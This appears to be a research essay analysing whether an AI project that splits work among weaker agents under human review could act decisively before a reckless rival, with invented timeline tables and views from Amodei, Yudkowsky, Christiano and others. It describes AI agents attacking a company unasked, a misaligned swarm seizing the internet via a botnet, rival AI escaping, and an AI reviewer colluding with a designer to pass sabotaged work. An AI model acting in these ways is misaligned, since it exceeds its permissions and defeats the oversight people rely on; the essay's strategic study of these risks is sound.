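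One or two years is far longer than any lead in the evidence above, and longer than the six to twelve months that Amodei gives for the American lead over China. A company that delayed that long alone would fall behind its rivals, and by his estimate all the American companies delaying together would fall behind China. His plan therefore has three steps. Each company gives outside evaluators access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries then agree on limits to the rate of progress, and governments try to extend the limits to authoritarian states. He also supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China, which would lengthen the American lead and allow a longer delay. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the first step. The other two need governments, and some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

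Amodei had another reason not to rely on one careful company. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. In September, he worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If one project spent a year on its own caution, another could let such a swarm loose during that time.

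Amodei's November essay gave numbers for a smaller version of the idea. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models, though safety work is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of full self-improvement and extremely dangerous capabilities. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, which is within Amodei's "year or two". But the real delay would be shorter, because researchers could continue working with the previous model during each wait.

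A slowdown that applied to everyone would help a decomposed project only if the project could work under a rule that kept its rivals from moving faster. At *g* = 5 to 10, one year covers a permanent multiplier of 5 to 10, and two years cover 25 to 100. This assumes that existing capabilities would keep getting cheaper at the same rate while companies held back on new ones. The same research often produces new capabilities and makes existing ones cheaper, so a slowdown would probably lower *g* as well, and each multiplier would then take more months to cover.

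## Does the overhead rule out a decisive act ahead of rival projects?

The overhead rules out a decisive act if the decomposed project would still be working when a rival's unsafe AI causes the catastrophe. To compare the two, start counting days when the leading project's models become good enough for a unified agent to carry out the act. The rival's models reach the same level on day *L*, so *L* is the lead, and the rival needs *R* more days to do whatever causes the catastrophe. The decomposed project can start on day *E*, when its models are good enough for the decomposed route, and then needs *D* days. It finishes in time if

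*E* + *D* < *L* + *R*

*E* is negative if splitting the work lets weaker, earlier models do it, and positive if the project has to train new models first.

The duration *D* consists of compute, steps that have to follow one another, and human review:

*D* = *mc* + *s* + *h*/(8*n*)

Here *m* is the overhead multiplier for compute, *c* the days of compute a unified agent would need, *s* the days of sequential design work, *h* the hours of review, and *n* the number of reviewers, each working eight hours a day. Adding the three parts assumes that they don't overlap. A project that reviewed finished pieces while working on others would be faster.

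### A worked case

Suppose a unified agent would need one day of compute on all the project's chips and 20 days for design rounds that have to happen in order, for a total of 21 days. A decomposed project with a compute multiplier of 15 would need 15 days of compute, the same 20 days of design rounds, and 12.5 days for 100 reviewers to do 10,000 hours of review, for a total of 47.5 days. These numbers are invented, although 15 is also Anthropic's ratio of token use in multi-agent systems to token use in ordinary chat.

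If the lead is seven weeks, the median time a model has recently spent at the top of Epoch AI's index, the rival catches up on day 49. If the rival's system can do harm as soon as it exists, for instance by escaping, the deadline for a decisive act is day 49. If the rival needs another 21 days to do anything dangerous, the deadline is day 70.

| Change to the case | Days needed | Against day 49 | Against day 70 |
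|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 1.5 early | 22.5 early |
| Half the token multiplier | 40 | 9 early | 30 early |
| Twice the token multiplier | 62.5 | 13.5 late | 7.5 early |
| Design rounds 10% slower | 49.5 | 0.5 late | 20.5 early |
| Reviewers take weekends off | 51.5 | 2.5 late | 18.5 early |
| Ten times the review hours | 160 | 111 late | 90 late |
| Ten times the review hours, half the token multiplier | 152.5 | 103.5 late | 82.5 late |
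| Ten times the review hours, 1,000 reviewers | 47.5 | 1.5 early | 22.5 early |

Halving the token multiplier saves a week, which doesn't change the outcome in either case. Requiring ten times as much review ruins the plan unless the project also finds ten times as many reviewers.

The token multiplier matters this much only because the unified agent is assumed to use every chip for a day. If it needed only a tenth of them, the decomposed project could spread its work over the rest, its compute would take 1.5 days, and the whole plan would take 34 days. Few jobs so far have been large enough to use every chip for a day. The port of Bun, which cost about $165,000, was far too small.

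The review figure is the least reliable of the invented numbers, because the earlier estimates for a million steps included 767 hours with an AI reviewer and 33,000 without one. At 33,000 hours, a hundred reviewers would finish the plan around day 77 and miss both deadlines. Finishing by day 49 would take about 300 reviewers, all of whom would have to understand the work well enough to judge it.

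So far *E* has been set to zero, meaning that both routes start with the same models. There is a little evidence that it could be negative. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, teams running either of two weaker Gemini models did slightly better at web research than the strongest model alone. If models from 60 days earlier were good enough for the decomposed route, the plan would gain 60 days, though the original staff still wouldn't have time for ten times the review. But web research is easy to split up, and nobody has shown the same for designing a machine. *E* could also be large and positive. Ten two-week rounds of distillation would make it 140 days, and the plan would then miss both deadlines however many reviewers the project hired.

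### Yudkowsky's argument from time

The best-known argument that caution takes too long is in *AGI Ruin*, an essay by Yudkowsky of MIRI. He argues that a weak system can be safe but would not stop another developer from destroying the world six months later, so the leading project has to use a system powerful enough to stop everyone else. His usual example is a system that could burn all GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He doesn't recommend doing this, and chose the example because it slightly overstates the power needed. He thinks an agreement among all the powerful actors to hold back would only postpone the deadline, because smaller and smaller groups would become able to build dangerous systems.

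The deadlines in Yudkowsky's essay range from six months to three years. These are guesses, but they are much longer than the leads measured in 2026. Even with ten times the review, the worked case would take 160 days, which is less than six months. So on his figures, the extra time needed to carry out the act in pieces wouldn't rule the approach out, though two of his other claims are stronger objections to it.

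One is that an AI system takes a long time to make safe before anybody can use it. He compares a responsible project, which hurries where it can but keeps at least a 25% chance of success, with one that cuts every corner. Both have the same ideas and similar computing resources. He expects the responsible project to need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. If the careless project took one year, the responsible one would need at least six more months, nearly seven times the 26.5 days that splitting added in the worked case.

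His reasons would apply to a decomposed system too:

- The project has to build monitoring tools that a careless rival does without.
- People have to inspect the parts, and can't drop a large opaque network into a place where they need to understand what happens.
- When people have to approve major decisions, they set the pace.
- The team has to stop and find the cause when something odd happens, instead of trying patches until the system runs again.

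He supports the 50% with comparisons, such as space probes that nobody can repair after launch, and operating on people rather than plants. These make it plausible that safety takes longer, but they don't measure how much. His most striking figure is that NASA has paid a hundred times as much per line for almost bug-free code, but a rich project can pay more without necessarily being slower.

His other damaging claim is that there is no "pivotal weak act", an act that a passively safe system could perform and that would stop every rival. He asks why anyone would need to wait for AI to do it if one existed. This objection matters most for the kinds of act that best suit decomposition.

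In his 2017 list *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, gives more detail about where the time would go. He imagines a team that could have its system improving itself within a year if it were reckless. The team then discovers that it can't monitor the system's reasoning, or that the system asks people far too many questions or far too few. Fixing any of these problems could take months, because everything inside the system depends on everything else. In one case the team gives up on training the system as a whole and separates its parts by hand, which takes "many months of effort". According to an introduction to the list, a careful group needs a large enough advantage in resources to reach artificial general intelligence more than a year ahead.

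Soares warns that the list is only what occurred to him on one day, and that the real difficulty may come earlier, when a team finds that its system wants to kill everyone and has no idea how to change that. Several of the listed delays come from taking apart a system that was trained as one piece. A project that divided the work among separate agents from the beginning would already have some boundaries between its parts, although each agent would still be opaque inside.

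### Christiano's answer is to avoid the overhead

Christiano wants methods with hardly any overhead, and doesn't argue that a careful project can tolerate a large one. He has written that he is most interested in alignment algorithms that are secure, competitive and scalable, and that he expects most research programmes to fail to deliver all three. In *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, Zhu describes the aim as assistants that are competitive with unaligned alternatives and only try to help the people they work for.

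If aligned systems were as capable as unaligned ones, careful developers wouldn't have to stop all the others at once. Zhu gives the example of two countries in an arms race that both know the danger but don't want to weaken their AI. Each builds systems by Christiano's method, and those systems help the two governments negotiate a treaty. In a worse version, the countries fight, and the side with the more powerful AI sets up a world government. Zhu considers this bad but better than extinction, because people are still in charge.

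Christiano hopes to reduce the overhead through distillation. This lowers the test's *D*, because a trained model answers in one call, but raises *E*, because the training has to happen first. A project that starts the rounds of training a year early has time for them, but one that waits until it has a seven-week lead doesn't.

Even if this reply is right, part of the case against explicit decomposition holds. A system that always needed 15 times as much compute as its rivals would fail Christiano's own requirement, though it could still do a single job.

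Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about *R*, the time between a rival's reaching a capability and a catastrophe. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano gave a best guess of one to five years between AI systems that double human productivity and systems that make human labour obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky would see a good chance that this would take only about a month. Christiano reasoned that the cost of running a given AI system halves in roughly a year, not a decade. Once such systems do people's work, halving their cost is like doubling the workforce, apart from some bottlenecks.

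If the transition takes years, a rival that catches up on day 49 does not necessarily cause a disaster that day, and the difference between 21 and 47.5 days is small. If the transition takes a month, a 47.5-day plan would outlast it. The leader's own models would also be out of date halfway through the plan, and the leader would be tempted to hand the remaining work to a newer unified agent.

### Do agents beat divided work?

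Gwern Branwen, an independent essayist, gives a more general reason to expect cautious arrangements to lose. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he says he thinks tool AIs, which only give people information and leave every action to them, will lose economically to systems that act for themselves, because people are slow. In his example of a trading program, a human overseer causes half the delay, so by Amdahl's law speeding up the software can at most double the overall speed.

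In the worked case, review takes 12.5 of the 47.5 days, so removing the reviewers would make the plan only about 1.4 times faster. But if better models and chips made everything else ten times faster, the other 35 days would shrink to 3.5 and review would take up 78% of the total time. The pressure to drop the reviewers therefore grows as the AI improves.

Branwen gives examples of people becoming less useful in such arrangements. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, people at first chose most of the moves. Later they picked among the program's suggestions, and from about 2007 games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square. Branwen also thinks that users check a system less as they come to trust it, so a project might keep its reviewers and still lose most of the benefit of review. He and colleagues found something similar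 at the software company where approvals without comment doubled.

He also argues that agents learn and reason better because they can choose what to look at. A medical trial that analyses its results as they arrive can often stop after a fraction of the patients a fixed design would need. Similarly, an agent can drop an unpromising line of thought and follow a better one, which a worker with a fixed brief can't do.

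He points out that an agent can always refrain from acting, so it can do whatever a tool can. The best agent is therefore at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough experience to know when acting doesn't help. The same reasoning applies to splitting work, since a unified agent can start subagents when they would help and work alone when they wouldn't. A rival can use whichever arrangement is faster, so the careful project would gain a speed advantage from splitting its work only if the rival organised its own work badly.

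Branwen's argument is about human approval and fixed instructions, but a decomposed system can have less of both than he imagines, because its subagents can search and use tools within their own pieces of the task. A critic also replied that most of a modern model's ability comes from learning to predict static data, which doesn't require agency, so limited systems might not be much less capable. Branwen accepts that regulation and fear of disasters could slow the adoption of agents.

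A project might have trouble finding docile AI tools for its subtasks. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the companion site to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents, and that companies encourage this because customers want it. The project would then have to restrict the systems itself, for instance by limiting what each one sees and how long it runs.

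Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Branwen. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objected to imagining advanced AI as a single mind pursuing a goal and proposed thinking of it as a large collection of services that each do some task. Because developing AI also consists of tasks, services could gradually take it over and speed up the development of further services. The improvement would happen across many systems instead of inside one opaque agent. In an EA Global talk of the same name (2018), he described agents as useful products of this technology but not central to it, and said he would argue that services were the short path to superintelligence.

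If Drexler is right, the unified agent is the inefficient design, and a decomposed project gives up little by avoiding it. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson interprets this as a claim about how "lumpy" tasks are. Hanson had already argued that one small system was unlikely to take off suddenly, because innovations seldom come in such large lumps. Drexler's version is that tasks don't come in large lumps either, so a single system that does everything has no great advantage.

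Measurements of multi-agent systems suggest that how well work divides varies by task. Research on a merger divided well, but building a wall in Minecraft didn't. Drexler's services would also divide work wherever that was efficient, which may leave pieces too large for a person to check. And a rival could use the same services to build an agent. Four years after his report, Drexler wrote that dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably, in the future he described. His argument makes a low overhead multiplier for compute more believable, but it doesn't remove the threat from a rival.

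### What a leading project could buy

Kokotajlo described three futures to show that the kind of competition determines which safety methods are viable. He didn't claim they were the most likely.

- In the first, an AI system reaches a level at which it improves extremely fast, and whoever controls it gains a decisive advantage. A project whose system is twice as capable and half the price, but takes 100 days longer to build, loses.
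- In a gradual takeover, billions of AI agents come to dominate the economy over several decades, and cost and performance matter much more than the date.
- In a long, mostly cold conflict between powerful factions, the best strategic advice wins, even if it is expensive.

The first future looks worst for a slow method, but Kokotajlo thought iterated distillation and amplification might cope with it. He estimated that its systems would be capable enough to cross the threshold and that the method wouldn't be very late. The extra cost would be only a minor problem, since the first project with such a system could attract enormous investment before using it, for instance by being nationalised, and could spend the money on alignment.

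In the worked case, paying for twice as many chips would save 7.5 days and paying for twice as many reviewers would save 6.25, bringing the total to just under 34 days. With unlimited chips and reviewers, only the 20 days of design rounds would remain, and a unified agent would have to wait for those too. Kokotajlo's reply is therefore a good answer to a large token bill, but more money can't shorten a long chain of steps, and it can speed up review only to the extent that there are qualified people to hire.

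The money would also have to arrive quickly. If the plan began with the compute and the project took three weeks to arrange a government takeover, the new chips would arrive after the compute had finished. To attract investors on that scale, the project would have to tell people what it has, but the introduction to Soares's list says a careful group must keep its methods secret or lose the lead that gave it time to be careful.

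A gradual future, in which nobody performs a decisive act, is worse for decomposed cognition. A decomposed system would have overhead on every job for decades while cheaper systems took its customers. Kokotajlo worries about this for aligned AI in general, because some unaligned systems will cut corners that aligned ones won't. He suggests hoping for a moderate race to be first, which leaves some time for alignment but not enough for small differences in cost to decide the outcome.

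### Planning for the act could shorten the lead

The test treats the lead as fixed, but the leader's plans can change it. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch argues against preparing for a unilateral act. He disputes the view that the best or only way to reduce the risk is for a team with aligned AI to forcibly shut down all other projects. If a laboratory is known to plan this, he thinks, the others will fear that it will destroy the world by mistake and will hurry to finish first. The laboratory would also have to hire people willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders, and its managers might wonder what those employees would do to them.

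Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, proposes that many institutions bring about the change instead of a single project. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices can disable equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. Some companies and states might design the devices, and others install them in their own territory. Critch admits that coordinating this would be very hard, and doesn't predict that it would succeed. He thinks it would be safer because the change would happen piece by piece, and easier because nobody would have to keep alarming everyone else.

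Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vaguer. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world and what would happen to countries that refused. Another commenter argued that any system able to recognise rogue AI would have to be large and complicated, so a rogue AI could probably hack it. These are good objections to the immune system, but even if they are correct, Critch could still be right that an openly planned takeover would make rivals move faster.

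His argument is a particular problem for a decomposed project because any of its reviewers could tell a rival or a journalist. In the worked case, the project needs a hundred reviewers for two weeks, or a thousand with ten times the review. If a leak brought the rival's date forward by two days, the plan would miss the earlier deadline.

Splitting the work could hide its purpose from the reviewers, since each sees only a piece. But reviewers who don't know what a component is for will find it harder to notice that it is dangerous, so the project would have to choose between keeping its purpose secret from them and letting them judge the whole design. Under Critch's distributed process, there would be less to hide, and the participating institutions would no longer be rivals, so the time limit would come from whoever stayed out.

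### A reckless rival or a safe unified agent?

The worked case's 21-day schedule for the unified agent includes no safety work. That fairly describes a reckless rival, and it sets the deadline. A careful leader that gave up on decomposition would need longer, because it would also have to make its unified agent safe.

The next table uses the earlier invented figure of 5,000 hours to inspect a unified agent's design, again with 100 reviewers. It also includes a possible 90-day delay for the leader to redesign the agent first, which is modest by the standards of Soares's list.

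| Route | Starts work on day | Days of work | Days of review | Finished on day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's unified agent, no safety work | 49 | 21 | 0 | 70 |
| Leader's unified agent, no safety work | 0 | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| Leader's unified agent, inspected | 0 | 21 | 6.25 | 27.25 |
| Leader's unified agent, redesigned and inspected | 90 | 21 | 6.25 | 117.25 |
| Leader's decomposed system | 0 | 35 | 12.5 | 47.5 |
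| Leader's decomposed system, after a month learning to split the job | 30 | 35 | 12.5 | 77.5 |

If an inspection is enough to make the unified agent trustworthy, the leader should use that agent, because it finishes 20 days before the decomposed system. If the agent needs the redesign, the decomposed system finishes about 70 days before the redesigned agent, the only safe alternative, despite using 15 times as much compute. The choice therefore depends on both the overhead multiplier and how hard it is to make a single capable agent safe, which Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about.

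In the last row, the project has to learn how to divide the job after its lead has begun, and the month this takes makes the plan miss even the later deadline. A project could avoid much of the delay by working out procedures on weaker models, and by finding and training reviewers, before it has a model that could carry out the act. This preparation takes money but uses none of the lead, and it is probably the least expensive way to improve the plan's chances. But it works only if the project knows well in advance which act it is preparing for. Soares's list includes a team that finds out late that its chosen act won't work and has to redesign the system for another one.

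AI reviewers could speed up the decomposed route much more, with the plan taking 36 days if human review fell from 10,000 hours to 767. But Yudkowsky warns that sufficiently intelligent systems might cooperate instead of checking each other. In his example, the AI that designs a nanotechnology system could promise half of everything to an AI reviewer that let a sabotaged design through. If the deal relies on verifiable promises, the reviewer has to work out whether the designer will keep its word, which Yudkowsky says systems of about human intelligence can't do. His warning therefore applies less to the weaker models a decomposed project hopes to use, but they could still miss the same flaws.

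### Search and design

The same overhead can rule out one act and leave another feasible, depending on how many steps must be done in sequence. Finding flaws in the world's software, which would be one part of Critch's immune system, is mostly parallel. Thousands of agents can examine different programs, and in many cases a test can confirm both the flaw and the repair. Designing a new kind of machine is mostly sequential, since each round depends on the results of the last.

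The next table keeps the compute figures from the worked case, one day for the unified agent and 15 for the decomposed system, and changes the other figures. The search has three days of sequential work, and tests cut the human review to 1,000 hours. The long design takes a unified agent 60 days of sequential rounds. It takes the decomposed system 90 days, because handing each round from agent to agent makes the rounds 50% longer. In each case the rival starts on day 49 and performs the same act with a unified agent.

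| | Parallel search | Worked case | Long design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified agent, days | 4 | 21 | 61 |
| Decomposed system, days | 19.25 | 47.5 | 117.5 |
| Ratio of the two | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Rival finishes on day | 53 | 70 | 110 |
| Decomposed system finishes first? | yes, by 34 days | yes, by 22.5 days | no, by 7.5 days |

Decomposition slows the search the most, making it almost five times slower, but the search is short enough that the decomposed system still beats rivals by the safest margin. On the long design, the decomposed system is less than twice as slow but loses the race. A multiplier for calendar time can therefore be misleading in a race unless it comes with the number of days.

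For the long design, even the leader's unified agent would finish after day 49. That would be in time only if the rival also needed weeks to do harm. The rival might not need weeks, because its AI could cause a catastrophe by a quicker method than the one the leader needs to prevent it.

Yudkowsky's example of a system that burns GPUs is the hardest kind of long design task. The machinery has to work in an open environment, and the project can't learn from a thousand failed attempts, because people would notice them. Soares similarly points out that nobody has a large set of almost-working nanotechnology devices from which a system could learn what to aim for. He also thinks catastrophic spacecraft bugs mostly come from a normally reliable part that gives a wrong but plausible output at a bad moment. Checks on separate pieces are likely to miss such errors.

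Yudkowsky's objection to weak acts is strongest against the remaining acts, which consist of searching. Repairing every program on the internet wouldn't prevent another laboratory from training a dangerous model on its own computers. He would also ask why people haven't already carried out a plan if it consists only of steps they can check.

A defender of decomposition can partly answer that by pointing to scale. No project could hire enough people to fill the depth-10 tree of consultations, but language models could do that work for hundreds of millions of dollars at most. AI could therefore make possible an act that is impossible today, even if each of its steps looks ordinary. Such an act might still not stop every rival. Improving software security would make some attacks by rogue AI harder and buy time, but it isn't decisive by Yudkowsky's definition. The acts he thinks would be decisive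 look more like the last column of the table, where a decomposed project with a seven-week lead finishes too late.
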